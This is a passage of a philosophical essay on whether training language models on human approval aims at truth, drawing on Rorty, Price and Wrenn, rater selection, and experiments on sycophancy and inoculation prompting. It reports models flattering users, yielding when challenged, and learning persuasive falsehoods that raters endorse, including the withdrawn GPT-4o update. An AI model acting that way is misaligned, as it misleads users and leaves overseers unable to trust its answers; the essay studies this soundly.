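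Evans and colleagues also saw a problem with requiring only that a system be honest, meaning that it says what it believes. If a false statement earns reward, the system can earn that reward and stay honest by coming to believe the statement. They call this "strategic delusion", and it is one reason they prefer to test whether a system's statements are true rather than whether the system believes them.

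Munn, Magee and Arora (2023), in *Truth Machines*, found several theories of truth in the way OpenAI built InstructGPT. The model is more likely to repeat a claim that occurs often in its training text, which resembles truth by consensus. The instruction to be helpful is closer to a pragmatic theory, which holds that what works is true. But the raters also know that objects fall downwards and that unicorns do not exist, and when they use that knowledge to choose answers, they bring in correspondence with reality.

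Munn and colleagues also asked a range of OpenAI models 100 times each to complete the phrase "Two plus two equals". Some of the larger models trained without human feedback answered "five" up to a quarter of the time, probably because the sum is famous from George Orwell's *1984*. All but one of the models trained with human feedback stopped doing this. Training on approval had made them more accurate, on a question where any rater can spot the error. Munn and colleagues still predict that models will "tell you what you want to hear", or else pass on a company's message or a familiar opinion. Their prediction depends less on the use of approval as a reward than on the assumption that developers will profit from answers while avoiding responsibility for whether they are true.

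DeVilling (2025) makes the most sweeping version of the argument in *The Polite Liar*. He draws on *On Bullshit*, in which the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, from the bullshitter, who cares only what impression he makes and not whether what he says is true. DeVilling removes the speaker's state of mind from this account, so a system can produce bullshit without being a bullshitter. On his definition, an assertion is bullshit when its force depends on how it will impress an audience instead of on the evidence for it. He thinks RLHF meets the definition by design, because in its rewards "truth carries no gradient", meaning nothing in them pushes the model towards truth.

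This view is too strong. The reward formula has no separate term for truth, but raters push training towards truth whenever they catch an error. Munn and colleagues report that OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to consider truthfulness. DeVilling's examples do not isolate the effect of approval. In one, a commercial model gives the exact time in Tokyo and then, when challenged, apologises for having no access to a clock. In another, a coding assistant explains how to use a software library that does not exist. Models without approval training also make things up. When Evans and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the nearest supermarket, it placed one on the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. DeVilling acknowledges that his paper is conceptual and presents no new measurements.

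"Indifference" may also be the wrong word. A model might have to keep track of the truth to learn which errors an audience will accept, which would make it closer to Frankfurt's liar than to his bullshitter. Deciding between the two requires measurements like those the *Machine Bullshit* experiments attempted.

### Are the raters Rorty's peers?

Arai and Tsugawa hold that a consensus theory of truth suits a model trained on feedback, so they welcome the conclusion that DeVilling deplores. How well the label "Rortyan" fits such a model depends on whether its paid raters resemble the peers Rorty had in mind.

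Peers in an inquiry usually need the answer. A chemist may build her next experiment on a colleague's result, and will then find out if it is wrong. A paid rater judges an answer to a stranger's question and moves on to the next one. InstructGPT had about 40 raters, and Munn and colleagues doubt that tired, poorly paid workers always choose with care. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that OpenAI screened for raters who agreed with one another, and that their agreement was 76%. Anthropic selected its raters for their writing skill instead, and their agreement was lower, at 63%. Screening makes the data more consistent, but it selects people who already agree, whereas Rorty valued agreement that people reach by talking.

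Some raters share in the inquiry because they asked the question themselves. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies and asks which they prefer, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that these votes help to train later reward models. These users care about the answer, but they asked because they did not know it, and the better reply may correct a mistaken belief they hold. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that rewards favor sycophancy more when the same person writes the question and judges the answers.

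Rorty's peers can also object and get a reply. Some developers let raters write comments as well as choose, but the comments become training data, and the answerer does not defend its answer to the rater. The rewards may even discourage it from defending its answers. In some of the conversations that Shapira and colleagues studied, the user responded to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In the conversations Rorty admired, this would be a request for reasons. The reward models favoured giving in to the user slightly more often after this challenge than when the user had only suggested a wrong answer.

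A rater who compares two answers hears another side in a minimal sense, but raters seldom hear one another. Some of the 70% who preferred the myth about the brain might have changed their minds if the other 30% had told them about brain scans. A lone dissenter can persuade a seminar with a good argument, but in the training data her preference counts as one vote, however good her argument is. The 30% can therefore only narrow the gap between the two answers' scores, and at a small β their view almost disappears from the trained model's answers.

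The standards can change as developers rewrite the raters' instructions, hire different people and collect new votes, so over several years the process might correct itself somewhat as a community does. But the developers decide on these changes, and raters have little say in them. Readers also don't know whose standards they are getting. Lodoen and Orchard describe the style of a chatbot's answers as an authorless argument about what good language sounds like, made by annotators whom the reader cannot identify or question.

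The label therefore fits Rorty's 1979 slogan fairly well, provided that "peers" means whoever is judging, since an answerer trained on approval does come to say what its raters let it get away with. But it fits his considered view badly, because he denied that social approval makes anything true and always allowed that a better audience might disagree. Approval training is a poor copy of the conversation he described, because one audience's verdict is final for the whole training run.

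Rorty's view still bears on how critics know that the raters were wrong. The researchers who found that crowdworkers had missed errors in assertive answers relied on their own careful checks. Rorty would say that they had found a better audience but still depended on one. A realist would reply that both groups' judgments are only evidence about the facts, and that the researchers' checks were the better evidence.

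## The view that raters supply evidence of truth

If raters' judgments are evidence of truth, a developer can use them as a nurse uses a thermometer. The nurse acts on the reading, but she doesn't think it defines the patient's temperature, and she will throw the thermometer away if it shows 39°C for every patient on the ward. Likewise, a developer can reward the answers that raters endorse without holding that their endorsement makes an answer correct, and can treat a wrong verdict as a measurement error.

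Nobody has to check a verdict against the bare facts to make this comparison. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that the feeling of being hot, thermometer readings, calibration standards and estimates of normal body temperature have adjusted one another over time. None of them defines fever, and each can expose errors in the others. Rorty could accept this, since it is a history of beliefs correcting other beliefs. The evidence view conflicts only with his 1979 slogan read as a definition of truth, because a patient can have a fever even when the nurse's colleagues accept a wrong reading that shows none.

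### What the raters are there to do

Whether endorsement is a measurement or something more depends on the job developers give their raters. Coyne describes three such jobs: extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supplying evidence, and exercising authority over how the system should behave. The evidence can be about the facts themselves or about the public's opinions, and Coyne's advice differs between the two.

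| Raters' job | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the verdicts | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own verdicts | As noise; a majority verdict will usually do |
| Give evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree with one another | A majority verdict will usually do |
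| Give evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of what the public thinks | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement, since the public disagrees | As part of the finding; record the share on each side |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to write this? | Not by agreement or by the designers' verdicts | By a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

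OpenAI's InstructGPT is an example of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In work from the same year, Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne reads as a request for evidence. His example of authority is "jury learning", a 2022 method in which a developer chooses which groups of raters will decide whether a comment is toxic, and in what proportions.

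Developers who mix these jobs can spoil the result. Dropping raters who disagree with the designers makes sense if raters are stand-ins for the designers, but it discards the information a poll of public opinion is meant to collect. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to ensure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne doubts that a rater could tell from this whether to apply company policy, her own judgement or the community's standards. Some combinations work, though. If the designers want true answers, a rater best extends their judgement by finding out what is true, so they should choose her for what she knows.

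Raters' own endorsement is the standard of correctness only when they have the authority to decide the question, as residents do when they vote to paint the town hall green. Within reasonable limits, their verdict then settles the matter. A rater who stands in for the designers is wrong if she misjudges what they would say, and a rater who reports on public opinion is wrong if she calls a joke harmless by most people's standards when most people are offended. The standard in these two cases is still somebody's approval, but it is the designers' or the public's. On a question of fact, nobody's approval is the standard. If an answer recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine, the dose is dangerous even if the raters, the designers and the public all like the answer.

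Coyne thinks authority is suitable for questions that reasonable people keep disagreeing about and that no independent standard can settle. He would let designers choose a chatbot's tone, and would consult public opinion about what is offensive. He would also use authority to settle whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won. The public's representatives would decide only whether the chatbot should answer, and their vote could justify silence but could not make Donald Trump the winner. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, makes the same distinction between the legitimacy of a process and the quality of the norms it produces.

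Ordinary paid raters would not have authority anyway. On Coyne's account, raters have it only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to be bound by their judgments. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly because they agreed with OpenAI. Raters with authority should also have real preferences to express. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing highly inconsistent raters from the data reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

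### Weighing verdicts as evidence

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, turn the evidence view into a training method. They assume that each pair of answers has a true label that nobody observes, and that each rater has her own error rates. A program estimates the true labels from the raters' verdicts and error rates, re-estimates the error rates from those labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

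Suppose that one rater, who is right 95% of the time, picks answer A, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, pick B. If their errors are independent and the two answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, A is about 89% likely to be the better answer. If the raters had authority over which answer is better, B would win by two votes to one. According to Huang and colleagues, most existing methods either take verdicts as the truth or give every rater equal weight. Many developers who would say that verdicts are only evidence may therefore be treating them as more than evidence in training.

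However, the program uses only the raters' verdicts, so a rater who knows that people use more than 10% of their brains could get a low reliability score if her colleagues believe the 10% myth. Checking factual raters by their agreement has the same weakness. If eleven raters each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, yet the raters agree with one another just as often. Huang and colleagues describe the inferred label as a statistical summary, not as the one objectively correct answer.

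Other evidence can expose errors that raters share. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, training it partly on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls the release the wrong decision and says the company is responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

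If the trial users' approval had been the standard, OpenAI would have had nothing to interpret. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly warns of faulty readings, but everyone ignores the warnings. OpenAI's expert testers were in much the same position as the monitor. Treating approval as evidence helps only if someone acts when other evidence contradicts it.

### Whether feedback can make truth the model's standard

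Designers may treat raters' verdicts as evidence of truth even if the model doesn't have truth as its own standard. *Are language models rational?* argues that feedback can give the model that standard. The argument begins with what makes a belief faulty. Someone who works elsewhere can imagine being head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake, but he is mistaken if he believes it, even if the belief makes him a more confident cook. False beliefs are defective, so truth is the standard of correctness for belief.

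In pre-training, developers adjust a model's internal states to improve its predictions of the next word in a text. The model may build up a picture of the world because this is an efficient way to predict what people write. But the function of these states is prediction, so if a simpler, false picture predicted better, its falsehood would not make it defective. Human feedback can reward other things, including truthfulness. If training then selects internal states because they contribute to truthful answers, truth becomes part of their function, and they can count as beliefs.

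The argument assumes that the model's internal states represent the world, that what training rewards can determine what a state is for, and that the feedback rewards truth. *Are language models rational?* raises the worry that the feedback may really reward what the rater believes to be true, and leaves it open. This is a serious gap, because when the rater is wrong, the reward follows her belief instead of the truth. A defender could appeal to the designers' purpose, since a bathroom scale is for measuring weight even if the factory adjusted it against a test weight that was slightly too heavy. But the standard then comes from the designers' intention and not from the feedback alone.

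Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the trained model is usually right. Norms of rationality apply to a person, who can be irrational by holding contradictory beliefs, but not to a toaster. The argument would show that such norms apply to some models, but not how well those models meet them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a paper on how a model's words can be about things in the world, likewise holds that feedback for truthfulness can give a model the function of stating facts. It draws a comparison with prey animals, which often react to predators that are not there because a false alarm does less harm than a missed attack. Their alarm response can have the function of detecting predators even if it is wrong most of the time.

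The argument also does not show that a model without such feedback ignores truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out that a system may track truth as a means to another goal. A model that predicts encyclopaedia articles, for example, does better if it gets capital cities right. According to Reynolds, human feedback corrects a model towards truth only if the rater's judgement draws on something sensitive to the facts, such as records, the results of running a tool, or what happened when someone acted on the answer. A rater can meet this condition by looking up the dose of a medicine, but not by going by the tone of the answer.

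### When endorsement becomes weaker evidence

How much an endorsement is worth depends on how often raters endorse true answers and how often they endorse false ones. Suppose they endorse 90% of true answers and 30% of false ones, and that an answerer's replies are true half the time. Of 100 replies, the raters endorse 45 of the 50 true ones and 15 of the 50 false ones. An endorsed reply is therefore true in 45 cases out of 60, or 75%. The general rule is:

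odds that an endorsed answer is true = odds beforehand × (endorsement rate for true answers / endorsement rate for false answers)

Here the odds beforehand are 1 and the ratio of the two rates is 3, which gives odds of three to one.

Now suppose that training makes the false replies more convincing, so that raters endorse 60% of them. They then endorse 45 true replies and 30 false ones, so only 60% of endorsed replies are true. If they endorsed 90% of the false replies, the same share as of the true ones, endorsement would be no evidence of truth. The designers still intend the raters to pick out true replies, and the raters may be as careful as before, but their endorsement is weaker evidence because the false replies have become more convincing.

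Adding raters is of limited help. Three independent endorsements make an answer about 96% likely to be true at the original rates but only 77% at the later rates, at which a developer would need eight to pass 95%. It is also doubtful that the endorsements are independent, since a polished falsehood that fools one rater will probably fool others for the same reason.

Training may also improve accuracy. If 70 of every 100 replies are now true, raters who endorse 90% of true replies and 60% of false ones will endorse 63 true replies and 18 false ones, so an endorsed reply is true about 78% of the time. That is slightly better than before training, although each endorsement is weaker evidence. The overall approval rate rises from 60% to 75% if the answers have only become more persuasive, and to 81% if they have also become more accurate. Because it rises in both cases, a developer who watches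 only that rate cannot tell which has happened.

The thermometer comparison is weakest here because training selects answers by the verdicts they receive, while a fever does not adapt to the thermometer. A model can therefore learn to give false answers that raters approve. On the evidence view, developers can address this by repeatedly measuring the raters' error rates on the model's latest answers, using questions with known answers. Someone who takes endorsement as the standard of correctness has no reason to make these measurements.

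### An intention that the reward leaves out

Suppose two developers start with the same model, prompts and votes, but one regards the votes as evidence of truth and the other only wants to know what is popular. If they run the same training, they get the same model. The difference in intention, which was supposed to separate evidence from popularity, changes only how the developers describe their work. It may still determine what the model is for, as with the bathroom scale, but it doesn't help predict the model's answers.

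What raters approve of is a fact about the world, and Reynolds notes that RLHF can make a model track it closely. He describes sycophancy as accurate tracking of the wrong target. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should be truthful unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains these rules, acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

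Defenders of the evidence view can reply that a developer who cares about truth would have collected different votes. She would have hired pharmacists to judge answers about medicines, asked them whether the dose was right, and given them time to look it up. Her intention would then have affected the model through the reward.

She can also change what the model reads during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on arithmetic problems to which the user had always proposed the correct solution. The training responses praised the user, agreed and then worked through the problem. These examples were consistent with agreeing whether or not the user was right, and the model learned to confirm wrong solutions too. The researchers then repeated the training with a line in each prompt stating that the user was correct, and left the line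 out when they tested the model. Most versions of this line made the model confirm fewer wrong solutions, although the training responses were the same. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the mechanism as "explaining away", in which the prompt already accounts for the agreement, so training does less to make the model more agreeable in general.

Another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that an added prompt worked when it described the unwanted behaviour, but an irrelevant phrase did not. In one prompt, Wichers and colleagues told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right. Much of the benefit disappeared when they changed "behave" to "respond". They trained the model on example responses, without using a reward.

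Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, did use one. Their model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and a simulated judge gave it some reward for agreeing even when the user was wrong. The size of this reward varied with how suggestible the judge was, which a label in the prompt told the model. In the test, the label said that the judge was not suggestible at all, a setting the researchers had left out of training. The model accepted wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six learned to use the label and three did not. The rewards also contained some information about truth, because the less suggestible judges gave more reward for a correction than for false agreement. The labels helped the model use that information,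 so the experiment does not show that words can supply an intention that is entirely absent from the reward.

Behaviour that such prompts suppress can also come back. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained with an inoculating prompt gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without it. But some innocent-looking instructions raised the rate considerably. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a new prompt revives the behaviour more strongly when it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one the training prompt produced.

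Both ways of conveying the intention to the model also depend on knowing how raters go wrong. Developers know that raters favour confident answers, so they can ask raters to check the facts, or tell the model during training that its raters are easily impressed. They can't use either method to correct for a particular false belief they share with the raters, because they don't know it is false.

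## Does aiming at endorsement differ in practice from aiming at truth?

If a developer shares a false belief with her raters, telling her to reward true answers instead of endorsed ones would not change what she does, because the answers she endorses are the ones that look true to her. Rorty thought that we are all in this position whenever we decide what to believe. If he was right, aiming at endorsement does not differ in practice from aiming at truth, and critics of approval training are relying on a distinction that nobody can use.

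Rorty's *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?* (1998) answers the British philosopher Crispin Wright, who held that truth is a norm for assertions in addition to justification. Rorty begins with the pragmatist maxim that "if something makes no difference to practice, it should make no difference to philosophy." Suppose a forager doubts whether her mushrooms are safe to eat. She can examine the gills, take a spore print and show the mushrooms to an expert. Each step helps her find out whether her belief is justified. Once she has finished, she can do nothing more to check whether the belief is also true. She may still wonder, like Descartes, whether everything she perceives is an illusion, but no test could settle that, and Rorty advises her to ignore it. He concludes that assessing truth and assessing justification are the same activity "when the question is about what I should believe now". On this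 view, someone told to seek the truth would do nothing different from someone told to find good reasons for her beliefs.

Rorty distinguishes "true" from "justified." A forager can have excellent reasons for thinking a food is safe and still poison herself, and the cautionary use of "true" is a reminder of that possibility. Rorty claims only that she can't use this distinction while deciding what to believe.

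Someone might have two goals even if they behave just as they would with one. Rorty compares people who think they seek truth as well as justification to an ancient archer who thinks she is trying to please the goddess Diana as well as hit the bull's-eye. Chase Wrenn's *Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry* (2005) points out that if Diana existed and only bull's-eyes pleased her, the archer would have two goals without doing anything differently. Rorty's argument therefore also needs the premise that truth, like Diana, isn't there to aim at. He gets it from minimalism, the view that to call "snow is white" true is only to say that snow is white, and that the sentence has no further property of being true. Wrenn and Huw Price, a philosopher who has long argued with Rorty about this, both accept minimalism for the sake of argument. They dispute Rorty's claim that aiming at truth as well as justification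 makes no difference in practice.

Rorty also denied that truth is a goal because he thought that, without a picture of inquiry getting closer to reality as it is in itself, truth becomes an ever-retreating target that we could never know we had hit. Wrenn replies that an engineer can try to design the most efficient refrigerator possible even if she can never know that she has succeeded. The aim still affects her work, because it keeps her trying new designs. In *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, Olsson also questions Rorty's conclusion, using a general theory of when it is rational to set a goal. These replies show that truth could be a goal, but not that someone who aims at truth would act differently from someone who only wants to satisfy her peers.

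### Price's third norm

Price looks for the difference in how people treat one another. In *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003), he distinguishes three norms for assertions. A speaker violates the norm of sincerity if she asserts what she does not believe. She violates the norm of justification if she asserts something without grounds she herself considers adequate. She violates the norm of truth if things are not as she says, however sincere she is and however good her grounds.

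To find out what this third norm does, he imagines a community that lacks it. The Mo'ans, named for "merely opinionated assertion", criticise only liars and people who speak without grounds. Suppose one Mo'an says that the well is safe to drink from, because her family has used it for years, and another says that it isn't, because two goats died beside it. Both are sincere and have reasons, so the Mo'ans see nothing left to discuss, and the two part as amicably as people who like different flavours of ice cream.

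If we disagreed about the well, each of us would think the other mistaken and would probably say so. Price calls truth the grit that makes individual opinions engage with one another. We treat disagreement as a sign that somebody is at fault, so we argue, and by arguing we sometimes discover who was wrong. We don't do this with tastes in ice cream, and Price takes that exception as evidence that we normally do.

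Price also says that Rorty's claim is empirical. If caring about truth adds nothing to behaviour, a community that cares about truth should behave just like one that cares only about justification, and in principle one could compare the two. He expects them to behave very differently, and he can say this without treating truth as a special relation between sentences and the world. In his 2026 essay he proposes that speakers establish the norm, at its most basic, by praising those who agree with them and blaming those who disagree.

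### The exchange with Rorty

Rorty heard Price first present the paper at a workshop in Australia in 1999, and later sent him comments. Knowles (2026), in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*, finds two replies in them. In one, Rorty says we argue over disagreements because we need to cooperate. Two people putting up a roof have to agree about whether the rafters will bear the load, so they argue until they do. They don't need to agree about ice cream unless, Rorty adds, the manufacturers decide to make only one flavour. On this account, a separate norm of truth adds nothing to the explanation.

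Price answers that this draws the line in the wrong place. Philosophers argue fiercely about questions that affect no joint action. People also disagree about whether an opinion matters for cooperation, and when they do, they assume somebody is mistaken. He could have added that someone acting alone can also be mistaken, such as a traveller who boards the wrong bus when nobody is relying on her to arrive.

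Knowles thinks the appeal to cooperation is better than Price allows. People often end an argument with "whatever" when it isn't worth continuing. Rorty wanted to change our habits as well as describe them, so he could say that we should drop more of these arguments. This position is consistent, but it gives up some of the original claim. If Rorty is recommending that people stop treating idle disagreements as faults, then people do treat them as faults now, and the norm already affects what they do.

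In his other reply, Rorty doubts that the Mo'ans are possible. He draws on Wittgenstein, Davidson and Brandom to argue that language can't develop far without cooperation, and that nobody can justify a belief by her own standards without knowing what it is to justify one by other people's. If the Mo'ans never tried to correct one another, an interpreter would have no reason to interpret their noises as assertions.

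Price thinks this objection supports him, because if nothing would count as assertion without the norm, then the norm makes an enormous difference. He wrote this in about 2008, a year after Rorty died, so Rorty never replied. In 2026 Price added that he could have put his answer in terms of what the English philosopher Bernard Williams called an imaginary genealogy, a story that imagines people without some concept to show what the concept does for those who have it. Williams's model was Edward Craig's account of why people would need a concept of knowledge, and such an account doesn't depend on whether the people in it could have existed.

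Price is right that an impossible community can still be instructive. But the story does not separate two things the Mo'ans lack, a norm of truth and shared standards of justification. Each of them answers only to her own standards. Rorty's remark about correcting one another restores the shared standards, but a community could have those and still treat a speaker as blameless once she had met them. Comparing ourselves with the Mo'ans therefore shows that some norm beyond private justification matters, without showing that it has to be truth. Price answers that people have also repeatedly challenged the standards of their whole community, which is a separate argument that Wrenn develops in more detail.

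### Marge, Homer and Bart

Wrenn gives an example with characters from *The Simpsons*. Homer believes that his son Bart has been arrested. His wife Marge may ask whether this belief is justified, in which case she has to find out why Homer holds it and whether he has overlooked anything. If she asks instead whether the belief is true, she has to find out about Bart, and Homer's reasons interest her only as possible evidence about Bart.

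A belief can be true or false whether or not it is justified. Homer might have believed that Bart was arrested because a usually reliable neighbour mistakenly told him so. Or, in Wrenn's example, he might have hallucinated the arrest after eating a very hot pepper on a day when the police really had arrested Bart. Marge could then agree with Homer about Bart while thinking that he wasn't justified in believing it. She has to agree with his belief if she calls it true, but if she calls it justified, she has to agree only as long as she has no better evidence of her own.

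Rorty's argument was about a person's own beliefs, so he could reply that Marge settles whether Homer is right by asking what she herself is justified in believing. Wrenn therefore turns to someone deciding for himself whether Bart has been arrested, and keeps Rorty's idea that a belief is justified to an audience when it meets that audience's standards. To make his argument concrete, suppose that people in the town accept anything they read on a certain gossip page, and the page reports the arrest. Someone who only wants a belief that his neighbours will accept has no reason to ask how often the page is wrong, because the answer wouldn't affect whether they accept it. Someone who wants to believe in the arrest only if it happened does have a reason to ask, and if the page has reported three arrests this year that never took place, he will call the police station to check.

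The practical difference is therefore a readiness to question the audience's standards. Wrenn finds this readiness in Peirce and Dewey, the pragmatists Rorty admired. Peirce compared several ways of settling a doubt, including clinging to what one already believes and accepting what those in power say. He preferred science because it tests both our beliefs and our methods against experience. Dewey thought people should give up methods of inquiry that past inquiries have shown to fail. Neither needed a theory of truth to hold these views. A pragmatist can call standards good if people who follow them tend to approve the belief that Bart has been arrested only when he has been, and can judge this by how such beliefs hold up later.

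Rorty could answer that nobody he respects would be content with the gossip page. The relevant standards would then be our best ones, which he attributes to "educated, sophisticated, tolerant, wet liberals", people willing to hear the other side and think through what follows. He could say that seeking justification by those standards already includes questioning the page.

Wrenn replies that Rorty has changed what he means by justification. Satisfying an audience is no longer enough to justify a belief, since the audience's standards must also be good. We find out whether standards are good, and whether beliefs that meet them tend to be true, in the same way, by seeing whether those beliefs survive as we become better informed and more imaginative. Wrenn agrees that pursuing justification then doesn't differ in practice from pursuing truth, but he concludes, contrary to Rorty, that if inquiry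 aims at justification in this demanding sense, it also aims at truth. For example, physicists who don't care whether protons are larger than electrons don't care whether experience will turn out as it would if protons were larger, so they can't care whether their belief about it would survive a better-informed audience.

Rorty thought that saying inquiry aims at truth would mislead the public, because people take "truth" to name a fixed destination. Wrenn replies that a remark can invite bad metaphysics without implying any, and that philosophers can explain what they mean. At this point the disagreement is mostly about wording. Rorty's claim that aiming at endorsement is no different in practice from aiming at truth is plausible if the audience is the best we can imagine, though even then it gives no reason to drop truth as a goal. The claim is false if the audience is an actual group with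 the standards it happens to have.

### McDowell, and the dispute in 2026

The philosopher John McDowell objects that Rorty leaves out what a judgement answers to. For McDowell, the idea of judging that things are a certain way includes the idea that the judgement is correct if they are that way and incorrect if they are not. For example, whether physicists would accept the claim that nobody has achieved cold fusion in a laboratory is a different question from whether anybody has achieved it. The second question requires only Rorty's disquotational use of "true", so McDowell can raise it without any theory of how sentences correspond to facts. Rorty resisted the phrase "answerable to the world" because he thought people answer only to one another. That position became harder to maintain after he conceded to Ramberg that true statements get things right.

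McDowell's objection concerns what makes a claim correct, whereas Rorty's maxim concerns what anyone would do differently. A pragmatist could grant that whether the claim about cold fusion is correct depends on what has happened in laboratories, and still ask how this changes the work of a physicist who already wants good evidence. Wrenn's argument addresses this question more directly, because someone who questions her community's standards acts differently from someone who only tries to satisfy them.

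The concession to Ramberg also complicates the defence of Rorty. Knowles reports that the philosophers Michael Bacon and David Macarthur think Price's criticism doesn't apply to Rorty's view. According to Macarthur, someone who meets her community's standards is still under pressure to change her view when better information, arguments or methods turn up, so Rorty's idea of justification already allows for progress. Bacon cites Rorty's remark that intellectual revolutions often start with people making unwarranted assertions. The Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, who was hardly aiming at his colleagues' approval, might be an example. In the 1840s he told colleagues in Vienna to disinfect their hands before delivering babies, and many of them rejected the advice.

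Knowles thinks this defence works mainly for the later Rorty, after his concession to Ramberg. If justification always carries this pressure to improve, Bacon and Macarthur also need to explain why people feel so little of it over some disagreements, such as those about ice cream. The earlier Rorty could explain this lack of pressure by the needs of cooperation, but he had less to say about why a whole community should change its standards.

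Price's account has its own difficulty. He explains the norm of truth as a natural habit of treating disagreement as a fault. Knowles, building on work by Paul Showler, asks what would happen if we came to believe this explanation. Someone who already suspects that political questions have no right answers might conclude that only a habit had kept her arguing about them, and stop. Price has replied that people could no more stop caring about truth than about food or sex, and that if the explanation did weaken the habit, this would be a reason to keep quiet about it, not to think it false. The habit's purpose also matters, and the psychologists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier have argued that the main function of human argument is to persuade others. If so, a person who learned this might struggle to keep seeing her arguments as a search for truth.

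Price could say instead that the habit helps people keep track of their surroundings. Knowles thinks this would remove the worry but require Price to give up too much, since he would then have to separate subjects in which beliefs track the environment from those in which they do not, perhaps including ethics. Price has spent much of his career opposing that division. The difficulty is serious for his general theory of language but less serious for his claim about behaviour, because a habit can make a large difference to what people do even if they would lose it on learning where it came from.

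### From the believer to the trainer

None of these philosophers is discussing how to train a model, so applying their arguments to training is an extrapolation. That extrapolation has to start with Rorty's qualification about what I should believe now. A trainer decides which of another system's outputs to reward, which puts her in Marge's position. If the answerer reports that the police have arrested Bart, she can ask whether the judge endorses the report, and she can also telephone the station. The two procedures can give different results.

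Rorty would correctly point out that the telephone call, like a measurement of the cake pans, only gives the trainer another belief. But his argument also needed the two aims to produce the same behaviour, and rewarding the judge's verdicts is different from rewarding agreement with the station's records. Rorty could describe the trainer's choice as one between a worse and a better audience, but she would still have to make it, and it could affect the model.

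The trainer has this choice only when she can check an answer against something besides the judge's opinion. If the answerer reports what Bart was thinking when the police came, there may be nothing to check the report against except somebody's sense of what is plausible. She is then in the same position as the forager who has run out of tests, and telling her to reward the truth is useless advice, as Rorty said.

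His argument also concerns someone forming a belief, while an answerer produces statements for other people. People can separate these activities too. A man selling a used car may know that the gearbox is failing and also know what will reassure the buyer. He only has to decide what to say, not what to believe, and he can easily aim at the buyer's agreement instead of the truth. Rorty's essay doesn't imply that these aims coincide. In Price's terms, the seller breaks the norm of sincerity before the norm of truth comes into question. Neither an approval reward nor a verifiable reward enforces sincerity, although a verifiable reward penalises wrong answers, much as Price's third norm would.

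### One model under two rewards

Price suggested comparing a community that has the norm of truth with one that lacks it. A researcher can't raise two human communities for this purpose, but she can train two copies of a model differently. Using questions with known answers, she rewards one copy when a judge who never sees the answer key endorses its reply, and the other when its reply agrees with the key. She keeps everything else the same, including the questions, the amount of training and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. She then gives both copies new questions and records how often the judge endorses each copy's replies and how often they are correct. She repeats the training several times because two runs with the same reward can differ by chance.

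The no-difference claim, applied to this judge, predicts that the two copies will score about equally on both measures. Whether they do depends on where the judge errs. Suppose he endorses only the correct answer to 800 of 1,000 questions, and only a particular wrong answer to each of the other 200. If each copy learns to give whatever earns it the most reward, the copy trained on his verdicts will win his endorsement on all 1,000 questions but be right on 800, while the copy trained on the key will be right on all 1,000 but win his endorsement on 800. The copies will give the same answers to the 800 questions he judges well. A researcher who used only easy questions like these would therefore conclude that Rorty was right, so she has to include questions on which the judge errs and report those results separately.

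She should also rule out the possibility that the copy trained on the key might do better simply because its rewards are more reliable, since the judge's verdicts contain errors and the key, we assume, does not. To test this, she can train a third copy on the key, with a 20% chance of reversing the reward each time it answers. This reward is wrong as often as a judge who errs on 200 questions in 1,000, but its errors favour no particular answer. A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the copy still does best by being right on every question.

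| Source of the reward | Average reward on the 200 questions, correct answer / the wrong answer the judge prefers | Correct answers out of 1,000, if training is ideal | Endorsed answers out of 1,000, if training is ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 0 / 1 | 800 | 1,000 |
| The key | 1 / 0 | 1,000 | 800 |
| The key, with 20% of rewards reversed at random | 0.8 / 0.2 | 1,000 | 800 |

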